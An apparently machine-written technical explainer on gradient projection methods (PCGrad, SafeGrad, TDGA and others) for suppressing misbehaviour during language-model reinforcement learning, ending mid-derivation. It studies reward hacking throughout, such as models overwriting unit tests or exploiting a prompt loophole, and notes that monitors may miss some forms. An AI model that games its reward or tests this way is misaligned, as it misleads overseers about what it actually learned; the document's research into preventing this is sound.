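# What multi-task gradient conflict research predicts about safety-constrained reinforcement learning

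## What it means to project a training update away from misbehaviour

In gradient projection, a developer removes a chosen component from each training update before applying the update to a neural network. Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, have used it since 2020 to stop progress on one task from undoing progress on another. In AI safety, developers use it when training a language model to earn reward tends to produce a known misbehaviour. They remove the part of every update that would make the misbehaviour more common.

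Often the misbehaviour is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is assigned instead of doing the intended task. For example, a model that earns reward whenever its code passes a set of tests can learn to solve the programming problems or to overwrite the tests. Both raise the reward, so ordinary training reinforces both. The developer hopes that projection will keep the problem solving and drop the overwriting.

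### Policies, rewards and gradients

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in these terms. The situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model's probability distribution over possible next tokens. A reward model or an automatic checker scores the finished response. The expected reward is the average score across the model's possible responses, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one.

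Training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, so that expected reward rises. Computing the gradient directly would take a sum over every possible response. The standard way out is an identity that turns the gradient into an average, which a sample of responses can estimate:

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

Here y is a response, r(y) is its reward and π(y) is the probability that the model gives it. In practice, the developer samples some responses, computes the change in the model's weights that would make each one more likely, multiplies each change by the response's reward, and averages the results. A policy-gradient step moves the model's weights a small distance in the direction of this average.

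Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several responses to each prompt. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this update is a policy-gradient estimate with the group average as its baseline.

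The task objective R is the expected reward that training tries to raise. The misbehaviour score B is the expected rate or severity of the unwanted behaviour, as measured by a detector. The detector is usually a monitor, a classifier that flags outputs containing misbehaviour. It may miss some kinds, so B covers only what the monitor catches. The gradients of R and B, written g_R and g_B, point in the directions in weight space that raise each quantity fastest. A developer can estimate g_B from the same sampled responses as g_R by replacing the reward in the formula above with the detector's score.

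Plain training repeats the step θ ← θ + η g_R, where η is a small step size. Each step changes B by roughly η (g_R · g_B). The inner product g_R · g_B is positive when the two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart, zero when they are at right angles, and negative otherwise. When it is positive, learning the task also teaches the misbehaviour. Projection changes the update so that its inner product with g_B is zero.

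### Three forms of the projection

The simplest form removes a fixed direction. The developer chooses a unit vector u, the misbehaviour direction, and subtracts from every task gradient its component along u:

g′ = g_R − (g_R · u) u

The projected update g′ is perpendicular to u, which might come from g_B at the start of training or from some separate measurement. The formula subtracts the component along u whatever its sign. If the task gradient points away from the misbehaviour, so that ordinary training would have reduced B, the subtraction removes that improvement too.

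One-sided projection repairs this. It alters the task gradient only when following it would raise B, and it normally recomputes the direction from g_B at each step:

g′ = g_R − (g_R · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B  if g_R · g_B > 0

g′ = g_R  otherwise

Here ‖g_B‖ is the length of g_B. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to protect models that a company fine-tunes on its customers' data, some of which may be harmful. The training is supervised, not reinforcement learning. After projecting the customer's gradient, *SafeGrad* also adds a separate gradient for safety, which matters a good deal.

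Misbehaviour may not fit in a single direction, and the remaining form works with a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then UUᵀg_R is the part of the gradient inside it. Projecting *against* the subspace keeps what lies outside:

g′ = g_R − UUᵀg_R

Projecting *onto* a subspace keeps only the part of the update that lies inside it, g′ = UUᵀg_R, and discards the rest. To do this, a developer must know where legitimate learning lies, whereas projecting against a subspace requires knowing where the misbehaviour lies.

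In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model for a few steps on clean data and recorded how each weight matrix changed. They found the main directions of that change with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by size. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each gradient that lay along the top one, five or ten directions. With more than one direction, their formula also multiplies each by its share of the total size, which shrinks the weaker directions further, so it is no longer strictly a projection.

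### Directions in weights and directions in activations

In this literature, "direction" can mean a direction in weight space or in activation space. The gradients g_R and g_B are vectors in weight space, which has one coordinate per weight, or billions for a large model. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, mostly work in activation space. Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next while the model processes a token, typically a few thousand of them, and particular directions in this space often track particular concepts. Researchers commonly find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into a large set of directions that people can label.

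An activation direction cannot be subtracted directly from a weight gradient because the two have different numbers of coordinates, but it can be used to edit the gradient of an individual layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, let G be the gradient for W, and let a be a unit vector in activation space. An update using G − aaᵀG does not change the layer's output along a, while an update using G − Gaaᵀ does not change how the layer responds to inputs along a. Deng and colleagues restrict changes on the output side.

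Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) worked on the input side in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They addressed the reverse problem of training for safety without damaging a model's general abilities. They ran ordinary reasoning text through the model, collected the activations entering each layer as the columns of a matrix K, and found the directions in which those activations were close to zero. They then projected the weight gradient from safety training onto those activation directions. Any resulting change Δ to the weights satisfies ΔK ≈ 0, so (W + Δ)K ≈ WK and the layer's outputs for those inputs barely change.

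*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a rougher way to link autoencoder directions to gradients. The method takes the inner product of each direction with the gradient at that layer's activations, weights it by how active the direction is, and averages over the text. Goodfire calls this "somewhat hacky" and says the field needs much better ways to interpret gradients.

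The number of dimensions a projection removes from an update depends on whether the direction is defined in activation space or weight space. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows and about 16.8 million entries, deleting one output direction from the gradient removes 4,096 dimensions of possible change in that matrix and none in any other layer. Deleting one weight-space vector u removes a single dimension across the whole model. An activation direction represents where a concept appears while the model runs, whereas g_B represents which weight changes would raise the misbehaviour score. A vector that detects a behaviour well therefore may not be the one along which the model learns it.

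### Misbehaviour as a second task

Safety projection becomes a multi-task problem if the developer treats −B, whose gradient is −g_B, as a second objective to maximise alongside R. The terms from multi-task research then apply, with some care about signs, because most papers in that field minimise losses while this setting maximises rewards.

Two objectives conflict when their gradients have a negative inner product, which means the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. A small step along one gradient then harms the other objective. R and minus B therefore conflict when g_R and g_B have a *positive* inner product. Measured conflicts can be slight. Yi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 between the task gradient and the safety gradient when the customer's data was clean, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16, or about 99 degrees, when all of it was.

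Scalarization means training on a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. Here the sum is R − λB, and its gradient is g_R − λg_B. The penalty weight λ is the amount of reward the developer will give up to avoid one unit of misbehaviour. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term unitary scalarization for the case in which every task has a weight of one.

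A model is Pareto optimal if no other setting of its parameters is at least as good on every objective and better on one. On a chart of every achievable combination of high reward and low misbehaviour, the Pareto optimal points form the outer edge of the achievable region, called the Pareto front. Scalarization, which optimizes a weighted sum of the objectives, cannot reach all of the front. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that it finds points where the front bulges outward, but only the ends of any section that curves inward.

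Pareto stationarity is a weaker, local condition: no small step improves every objective at once. Picture two ropes pulling on a ring in exactly opposite directions. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, define it by the existence of weights, none negative and together adding to one, that make the weighted gradients cancel. For R and minus B this requires some w between 0 and 1 with

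w g_R − (1 − w) g_B = 0

so either g_R and g_B point the same way or one of them is zero. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary. The converse holds under extra assumptions such as strict convexity, roughly that each loss has the shape of a single bowl, and neural networks do not satisfy them. A model stuck on a poor local peak of R is Pareto stationary too, however much it misbehaves.

### Editing both gradients or only one

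Gradient surgery methods edit each objective's gradient before combining them. The best known is PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"). *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it and reported large gains over ordinary joint training. PCGrad compares each task's gradient with those of the other tasks in random order, removes any component that conflicts, and then sums the edited gradients. In reinforcement learning, the procedure is the same but uses policy gradients instead of loss gradients.

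Applied to R and minus B, in a step where they conflict, PCGrad gives

g_PC = [g_R − (g_R · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B] + [−g_B + (g_R · g_B / ‖g_R‖²) g_R]

The left bracket is the same one-sided projection as before. The right bracket, which a safety projection leaves out, is the gradient that lowers misbehaviour, projected so that it does not harm the task. The left bracket's inner product with g_B is zero. The right bracket's is −‖g_B‖² sin²φ, where φ is the angle between g_R and g_B, and this is negative unless the two gradients lie along the same line. PCGrad therefore lowers misbehaviour at almost every step, while one-sided projection only avoids raising it.

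An example with two parameters shows how the methods differ. Let g_B be (2, 0), and let g_R be (3, 4) in the conflicting case and (−3, 4) in the non-conflicting case. The table gives the first-order change in R and B per unit of step size. The fixed direction is u = (1, 0), and the weighted sum and SafeGrad both give the safety term a weight of one.

| Update rule | Conflict: R | Conflict: B | No conflict: R | No conflict: B |
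|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task gradient | +25 | +6 | +25 | −6 |
| Fixed direction removed | +16 | 0 | +16 | 0 |
| One-sided projection | +16 | 0 | +25 | −6 |
| Weighted sum | +19 | +2 | +31 | −10 |
| PCGrad | +16 | −2.56 | +31 | −10 |
| SafeGrad | +10 | −4 | +31 | −10 |

Under conflict, PCGrad gains as much reward as one-sided projection and still lowers B. The reward gains are equal whatever the numbers, because the right bracket is always orthogonal to g_R. One-sided projection lowers B only when the task gradient would already lower it. If a model cheats on a fifth of its tasks when training begins and every step conflicts, even a flawless one-sided projection will leave it cheating on about a fifth of them.

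PCGrad and safety projection differ in their aims as well as their formulas. Yu and colleagues wanted good average performance across all tasks, and they say conflict does no harm by itself, because averaging the gradients still improves the total. They blamed slow learning on conflict combined with gradients of very unequal size and a sharply curved loss, and they designed PCGrad to address that combination. A developer who projects updates for safety wants to keep one particular objective from getting worse. Evidence that PCGrad speeds up joint training is at best indirect evidence that projection will protect that objective.

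*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) edits both the reward gradient and the safety gradient when they conflict, projecting each against the other and combining the results with adjustable weights. When they don't conflict, it combines them unedited. SafeGrad projects only the task gradient, then adds the whole safety gradient. Both methods include a term that actively reduces the misbehaviour, so their results are weak evidence about a one-sided projection used alone.

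### Setting a limit instead

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises R subject to B ≤ b, where b is the level of misbehaviour that the developer will tolerate. A standard method maximises R − λ(B − b) instead, and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ during training. The multiplier grows while B exceeds b, which increases the penalty for misbehaviour, and shrinks towards zero once B drops below b. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this method to language models by alternating GRPO steps, in which constraint violations count as negative reward, with steps that adjust the multipliers. The multiplier responds to the level of misbehaviour, whereas projection responds only to how an update would change that level. Projection will slow task learning to avoid increasing a misbehaviour that occurs once in a million responses, if the gradients conflict,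 but it will not reduce one that occurs in half of them.

### Three views of the result

The optimistic view is that projection prevents misbehaviour with little loss in task performance, because most of what the model learns from the task gradient is unrelated to the misbehaviour. Yi and colleagues report such results for harmful fine-tuning data.

One can also view projection as just a penalty whose weight is not chosen explicitly. In the conflicting case above, the one-sided update is (0, 4), and a weighted sum with λ = 1.5 produces the same step. Kurin and colleagues' experiments in multi-task learning support this view. They found that no specialised method, including PCGrad, consistently beat a plain sum of losses with ordinary regularisation.

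Goodfire is the most pessimistic about projection. It argues in an essay that if the data rewards a concept, removing a predetermined direction for that concept "will eventually fail", because the model will come to express the concept another way.

All three views allow the curve for B to stay flat during training, at least for a while, so a flat curve would not show which view is right. The views differ on how much of the task the model fails to learn, where training converges, and whether the projection still works with noisy gradient estimates and with optimizers that rescale the update afterwards. They also differ on whether a well-tuned penalty would have had the same effect, how much of the misbehaviour the measured direction captures and for how long, and what happens to behaviours that no monitor is scoring.

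## The view that projection prevents misbehaviour at little cost to the task

Developers who expect projection to prevent misbehaviour with little loss of task performance rely on a geometric argument. If only a small part of the task gradient points towards the misbehaviour, removing that part eliminates the whole immediate rise in B and gives up very little of the immediate gain in reward.

### What a projected step costs

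Let φ be the angle between g_R and g_B. A plain step of size η raises expected reward by about η‖g_R‖². Projection subtracts the part of g_R that lies along g_B, which has length ‖g_R‖ cos φ, so the projected step raises expected reward by

η (g_R · g′) = η (‖g_R‖² − ‖g_R‖² cos²φ) = η ‖g_R‖² sin²φ

Projection therefore keeps a fraction sin²φ of the task's immediate gain and loses the remaining cos²φ. The loss is 9 percent when the cosine is 0.3 in size and 81 percent when it is 0.9. For the strongest conflict that Yi and colleagues measured, a cosine of 0.16 in size, the loss would be less than 3 percent.

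Projection prevents a rise in B of η‖g_R‖‖g_B‖ cos φ. This rise is proportional to the cosine, while the task progress lost is proportional to its square, so projection prevents more misbehaviour per unit of lost progress as the conflict weakens. When the cosine falls from 0.2 to 0.1, each projected step prevents half as much misbehaviour and loses a quarter as much task progress.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that among all directions that leave a chosen set of objectives unchanged to first order, the projected gradient improves the trained objective fastest per unit of distance. If the constraint covers several perpendicular directions, the reductions in improvement add up, so ten directions with a cosine of 0.1 each reduce the improvement from a gradient step by 10 percent.

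All of this holds for one small step from the current weights. A model that loses 3 percent of its gain at each step may reach the same reward a little later, or it may never learn a skill that depends on the gradient component that projection removes.

### Why the cosine might be small

Two random vectors in a space with d dimensions have a cosine of roughly 1/√d. With a billion weights that is about 0.00003, so projecting out a random direction would do no measurable harm to the task. *Holder Policy Optimisation* (2026) uses this argument about high-dimensional spaces to justify treating the gradients for different tokens in a response as nearly orthogonal. It adds that different neurons respond to different linguistic patterns, so the gradients for different tokens reach different weights.

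Although real gradients are not random, the cosines measured between unrelated tasks tend to be small. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) probed 112 robot tasks and found mean cosines between −0.0002 and 0.0042, with just under half of the 6,216 pairs in conflict. Cosines also seem to be smaller in larger models. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained language models of different sizes on ordinary text with a rare artificial task inserted. They compared the task's gradient with the gradient from the surrounding text, using only the first-layer neurons most involved in the task. The average cosine was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and 0.00008 in one with a billion, although it still varied by about 0.02 from batch to batch.

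Gradients for related skills can overlap much more. For a model of about 400 million parameters, *TFGN* (2026) reports an average absolute cosine of 0.04 between gradients from six kinds of text, but 0.42 between those from Python and JavaScript. That model used the paper's own training method, which aims to keep such gradients from overlapping.

Reinforcement learning may reduce the overlap further. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) note that GRPO subtracts the average score of each group of responses, so the scores within a group add up to zero and whatever the responses' gradients have in common cancels. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, has no such cancellation. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they compared the vectors that make responses more likely in maths, science, logic and coding. The cosines between tasks were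 about 0.001 under reinforcement learning and 0.1 under supervised fine-tuning.

The theorem from Zhu and colleagues supports this view less strongly than their measurements do. It bounds the inner product of two tasks' gradients by the product of two typical gradient lengths, which are small in reinforcement learning. But short gradients can still point the same way, and the share of the task gradient that projection removes depends only on the angle between the two gradients. To derive near-orthogonality, Zhu and colleagues also assume that samples from different tasks are independent.

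That assumption fails for R and B because a developer usually computes both gradients from the same responses. For example, a batch of 100 responses to coding problems might contain 10 that overwrite the tests and pass, 27 that pass honestly and 63 that fail. Suppose the weight changes that make each response more likely are equally long and at right angles to each other, as expected from the high-dimensional argument, and the developer subtracts each score's batch average. The cosine between g_R and g_B then equals the correlation between passing and cheating, which is 0.43 in this batch regardless of how many weights the model has. Projection therefore reduces the immediate reward gain by 19 percent.

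The cosine is small in this example because cheating is rare. If one response in 100 cheats and the honest ones still pass 30 percent of the time, the cosine is about 0.15 and projection reduces task progress by about 2 percent. If half the responses cheat, the cosine is 0.73 and the reduction is 54 percent. These figures are only a guide, because real responses overlap, and two that cheat in the same way probably overlap a good deal. They suggest that a developer should start projecting before the misbehaviour becomes common.

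The best argument for projection is that it can speed up learning of the intended task even while it slows the growth of measured reward, provided that the detector catches the cheating. In the example, the lost 19 percent is measured reward, some of which came from cheating. In the batch with 10 cheats, the projected step raises the share of responses that pass honestly by 11 percent more than the plain step does, because the plain step also makes cheating more likely, which takes probability away from honest solutions.

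When the cosine between the task and safety gradients is small, projection removes little of the task gradient, but training on the task can still harm safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared gradients with the direction that leads back to a model's weights before safety training. Across all the weights, the cosine was about 0.006, even where a significant correlation existed. In one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, counting only the weights that safety training had changed most raised the cosine from 0.029 to 0.119. A step's effect on the other objective also depends on the lengths of both gradients, and small effects can accumulate over thousands of steps. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) proves that one set of weight changes can alter the outputs produced by another even when the two sets are orthogonal.

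### What PCGrad's inventors reported

Much of the early optimism about projection came from PCGrad. Yu and colleagues called conflict, unequal gradient lengths and high curvature the "tragic triad" of joint training. When one task's gradient is much longer than another's, it dominates the summed gradient. If the loss also curves sharply, a step helps the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than their gradients predict. In a two-dimensional example with these properties, the Adam optimizer stalled in a narrow valley, while Adam with PCGrad got through it.

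Yu and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods in image classification, scene understanding and reinforcement learning, including an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. Later researchers dispute these gains because they could not reproduce them when comparing against carefully tuned weighted sums.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, one PCGrad step reduces the total loss more than one ordinary step does. One condition concerns the angle φ₁₂ between the two tasks' loss gradients:

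cos φ₁₂ ≤ −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

The fraction on the right equals 1 when the gradients have the same length and shrinks towards zero as the lengths diverge. At a cosine of −0.16, one gradient must be at least 12 times as long as the other, and at −0.05 it must be about 40 times as long. The theorem also requires high curvature and a large enough step.

When the gradients conflict only weakly, projection does little harm to the task, but PCGrad's promised speed-up is also unlikely unless the gradients have very different lengths. An optimist therefore cannot easily claim both benefits. For safety training, limiting harm to the task matters more than the speed-up.

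### SafeGrad and harmful fine-tuning data

SafeGrad tests the claim that projection does little harm to task performance, though it does so on language models trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Yi and colleagues simulated a company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's 1,000 examples, 5 to 25 percent of which pair a harmful request with a harmful answer. The company also has 100 trusted safety examples. In the main experiment, Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. A separate classifier then judged the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

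| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 49.36 | 94.29 |
| SafeInstr: safety examples mixed into the data | 22.84 | 94.22 |
| PTST: safety prompt left out in training, restored in use | 11.70 | 93.39 |
| SafeGrad | 4.02 | 93.71 |

SafeGrad lost about half a point of accuracy, which fits the small cosines. The results on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were similar. On grade-school maths problems, SafeGrad scored higher than plain fine-tuning, at 66.2 percent against 60.0.

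The projection's contribution to safety is harder to determine because SafeGrad also adds a gradient that pulls the model's answers on the safety examples towards those of the original model. It does this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Yi and colleagues did not test this gradient without the projection. When they replaced it with ordinary training on refusals, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4.4 to 11.7 percent with 20 percent harmful data.

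SafeInstr, which uses no projection, produced 32.7 percent unsafe answers at the same level of contamination, compared with 11.7 percent for SafeGrad. This is the closest the paper comes to testing projection alone, but the two methods also weight safety differently. SafeGrad gives the safety gradient the same weight as the task gradient at every step, whereas SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples into 1,000 others, which gives safety roughly a tenth of the weight. A weighted sum with a heavier safety term might have closed much of the gap.

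There is still some reason to think that projection helps prevent misbehaviour. At the start of training the model is identical to the original, so the KL gradient, which serves as the safety gradient, is zero. It stays small until the model has drifted. If the two gradients are simply added, a large task gradient can outweigh the safety gradient. Projection uses only the direction of the safety gradient, so it removes the same component of the task gradient however small the safety gradient is.

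A more recent paper, *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), found that the task and safety gradients conflicted in a large fraction of steps when a Llama model was fine-tuned on the same sentiment task. At each such step, its defence randomly chooses which of the two gradients to project, so that the same objective is not always the one compromised. The paper reports attack success rates near zero with little loss of accuracy. These results are only partly due to projection, because the method also switches off the neurons most responsible for refusals during training, to make the model spread that function across more neurons.

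### Protecting abilities from safety training

A developer can instead project the *safety* gradient to protect a model's general abilities. The formula for lost progress still applies, but the developer now loses some progress on safety.

Sun and colleagues call their version Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). They take up to 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers and compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set. They then remove from every safety gradient the part that lies in the plane spanned by those two gradients. They tested the method on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training each model first to imitate safe answers and then to prefer the better of two answers. Projection raised the average gain over the starting model from 19.74 to 32.98 percent on Llama and from 33.98 to 42.74 percent on Qwen.

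Those averages make the benefit look larger than it was. Each is the mean relative change across ten benchmarks, one of which, SimpleQA, consists of factual questions that these models almost never answer correctly. Llama scored 1.90 percent on it before training, 0.28 percent after ordinary safety training, and 3.28 percent after training with projection. In relative terms, these are changes of −85 and +73 percent. SimpleQA accounts for more than all of the improvement in Llama's average and most of the improvement in Qwen's. Sun and colleagues advise readers to check the individual benchmarks.

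Projection still does better on the individual scores, but by a smaller margin. On a test of instruction following, Llama scored 67.28 before safety training, 43.25 after ordinary safety training and 57.67 with projection. But projection lowered Llama's score on WildChat, one of the four safety benchmarks, from 59.4 to 45.8. It worked better on Qwen, raising the instruction-following score from 51.94 to 63.96, almost the original level, without lowering any safety score by more than about two points.

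The projection worked only while the gradient measurements were recent. In the preference-training tests on Qwen, Sun and colleagues got a SimpleQA score of 3.35 when they recomputed the plane every five steps. When they computed it only once, the score was 1.50, no better than without projection.

Niu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which brings their test closer to a safety-constrained setting. A safety classifier supplied the reward, and the projection protected the model's processing of 1,000 samples of common-sense, maths and coding text. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench test fell from 13.83 to 0.50 percent. Accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 81.65 to 81.96 percent, and the coding score barely changed. On Llama3-8B, the largest loss of ability was about three points, in instruction following.

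Niu and colleagues also ran GRPO without projection, both with and without a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Without the penalty, the model became safe but lost general ability. With the penalty, it kept its general ability but gained much less safety. The model trained with projection did well on both. However, they tried only the default penalty weight of 0.1, so the experiment does not show how well a tuned penalty would do. Projection also did not eliminate the trade-off. As they increased the amount of protected text from 500 to 2,000 samples, general ability improved but safety declined.

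These results show that projection can protect one objective while a model trains on another, with little loss in performance on the second. They are less informative about reward hacking, because safety training does not reward a model for getting worse at arithmetic. A loophole in the reward function lets a model earn reward by misbehaving for as long as the loophole exists, so reinforcement learning will keep favouring any way of exploiting it that the projection misses.

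### Keeping only trusted directions

Deng and colleagues directly tested whether projection prevents reward hacking. Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), projects gradients onto directions learned from clean data. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 24,379 maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. They then measured the true reward by testing the model with the loophole removed.

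The idea came from comparing a clean training run with one that ended in hacking. For each weight matrix, Deng and colleagues found the main direction in which the weights had changed by step 20 and again by step 80. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.8 in the clean run. In the hacking run it averaged about 0.2 lower, and in the worst layers it sometimes fell below 0.1. They concluded that a model starts hacking when its updates turn away from the direction of honest learning, and that keeping the updates in that direction should prevent hacking.

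They compared TDGA with ordinary reinforcement learning, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and gradient regularization. The last two steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference to the reward. Gradient regularization does this by penalising large gradients. It was a serious competitor because Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) had found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it outperformed a KL penalty and stopped a model from fooling an AI judge.

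The table gives the true reward at its peak and after one and two epochs (full passes through the data). The rank is the number of trusted directions in each weight matrix.

| True reward | Ordinary training | Gradient regularization | SAM | TDGA, rank 1 | TDGA, rank 5 | TDGA, rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.525 | 0.522 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| After one epoch | 0.190 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.516 | 0.518 | 0.532 |
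| After two epochs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.514 | 0.529 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the measured reward climbed to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps as the model learned to use the loophole. By the end of the second epoch, the model could no longer solve any of the problems without it. With TDGA at rank 5, the true reward was still 0.529.

TDGA permits only the few directions learned from clean data and blocks everything else, rather than removing a misbehaviour direction. It doesn't measure the misbehaviour, so in principle it can stop a form of hacking that no detector would catch. The usual argument that projection has little effect on the task is reversed here, because a random gradient would lose almost everything. In a weight matrix with 4,096 rows, five output directions make up about 0.1 percent of the total. The model can keep learning only if honest progress lies mostly within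 those few directions.

Some independent evidence supports this view. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model on each of four kinds of reasoning, reduced each copy's weight changes to their single largest direction, and merged the results. The merged models kept about 95 percent of the separately trained models' performance at 1.5 billion parameters and 97 percent at 7 billion.

A lower rank is safer, but a higher one gives the model more freedom to learn. With one direction, the measured reward did not reach the hacking level in 400 steps. With five or ten, the model reached a higher peak, but Deng and colleagues describe those runs as free of hacking only up to step 200. If the stated batch size counts individual responses, two epochs come to about 190 steps, so the impressive two-epoch results stop just before the higher ranks may begin to fail. The differences between ranks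 are also small, and the table has no error bars.

The table also omits a score for the model before reinforcement learning, so a true reward that holds steady near 0.52 could mean either that the model learned honestly or that the projection left it almost unchanged. A run with five random directions in place of the trusted ones would help distinguish these two explanations.

Deng and colleagues call their workshop paper a preliminary study, and it covers one small model and one loophole. They do not say whether the competing methods also used the clean data. A fair comparison would give every method the same warm-up on that data, or at least mix the same examples into its training. None of the competing methods subtracted a penalty from the reward for using the loophole, so the experiment cannot show whether a well-chosen penalty would have worked as well.

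## The view that projection is a penalty whose weight nobody chose

When the gradients conflict, a projected step is identical to a step on reward minus a weighted penalty for misbehaviour. Projection still trades reward against misbehaviour, but a formula recalculates the penalty's weight at every step. On this view, projection should do about as well as an ordinary penalty with a sensible weight, and no better. Most of the evidence comes from supervised multi-task learning, where careful tests have found little or no advantage for gradient surgery over a well-chosen weighted sum.

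### The penalty inside the projection

One-sided projection subtracts a multiple of g_B from g_R. If λ_t stands for that multiple at training step t, the projected update is

g′ = g_R − λ_t g_B, where λ_t = (g_R · g_B) / ‖g_B‖²

With λ_t held constant, the right-hand side is the gradient of R − λ_t B, a scalarized objective with penalty weight λ_t. The weight is zero when the gradients don't conflict.

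A step on R − λB changes B by about η(g_R · g_B − λ‖g_B‖²). The change is positive when λ is below λ_t and negative when λ is above it. Projection therefore applies the smallest penalty that stops B from rising at that step.

For the previous section's batch of coding responses, with 10 cheats, 27 honest passes and 63 failures, λ_t is the average reward of the cheating responses minus the average reward of the others, or 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, under the same simplifying assumptions. Projection then has the same effect as cutting the reward for a cheat to 0.3, the average reward for responses that don't cheat, so the update neither encourages nor discourages cheating.

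A developer could instead choose a penalty weight of 1, so that a cheat earns nothing, just like a failure. The table compares the immediate effects, scaled so that the plain step's effect has size 100 in each column.

| Update | Penalty weight | Measured reward | Cheating | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task gradient | 0 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| One-sided projection | 0.7 | +81 | 0 | +111 |
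| Fixed penalty | 1 | +73 | −43 | +116 |

The fixed penalty lowers measured reward more than projection does, but it reduces cheating and teaches honest solutions slightly faster. A weight of 1 is an easy choice here because a pass is worth one point. The right weight is much less obvious when a learned reward model scores the task and the detector rates severity on its own scale.

Projection spares the developer from choosing a penalty weight, but its formula takes no account of how much the misbehaviour matters. The weight can be written as λ_t = (‖g_R‖ / ‖g_B‖) cos φ, which depends only on the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them. If the developer decides that the misbehaviour is ten times worse than first thought and multiplies the detector's score by ten, g_B becomes ten times longer, λ_t becomes ten times smaller, and the projected update does not change. With a fixed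 λ, the same change would make the penalty ten times larger.

The identity holds for one step at a time. Because λ_t depends on the model's weights, the full gradient of R − λ_t B contains an extra term, −B∇λ_t, which projection leaves out. In general, the projected update is not the gradient of any fixed function, so a projected run does not maximise any single objective that the developer could write down and inspect.

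Other forms of projection also amount to penalties. Removing a fixed direction u is equivalent to penalising movement along u with a weight of g_R · u. When the task gradient points away from the misbehaviour, this weight is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus for movement along u. Removing a subspace applies a separate weight to each direction in it. SafeGrad subtracts λ_t g_B and then adds a safety gradient multiplied by a constant ρ, which the developer sets by hand. If that safety gradient is −g_B, the total penalty weight under conflict is λ_t + ρ, where the developer chooses ρ and the projection formula determines λ_t.

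A developer can also project only partly, by removing a fraction α of the conflicting component. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) does this to vary the conflict between interpreting and generating images in models that do both. For R and B, the penalty weight would then be αλ_t. Values of α between 0 and 1 would slow the growth of misbehaviour, and values above 1 would reverse it. The developer again chooses the strength of the penalty explicitly, but sets it relative to λ_t rather than in units of reward.

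### PCGrad as a change of weights

Kurin and colleagues proved a similar result for PCGrad, showing that it is equivalent to dynamically rescaling the task losses (Proposition 3). Removing the part of one task's gradient that opposes a second task's gradient is the same as adding a positive multiple of the second gradient to the first. After all the projections, PCGrad's update is therefore a sum of the original gradients, each with a weight of at least one. Each conflict adds at most the ratio of the two gradients' lengths to that weight. With more than two tasks, the weights are also random, because PCGrad projects in random order.

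For R and minus B in conflict, collecting the terms gives

g_PC = (1 + a) g_R − (1 + λ_t) g_B, where a = (g_R · g_B) / ‖g_R‖²

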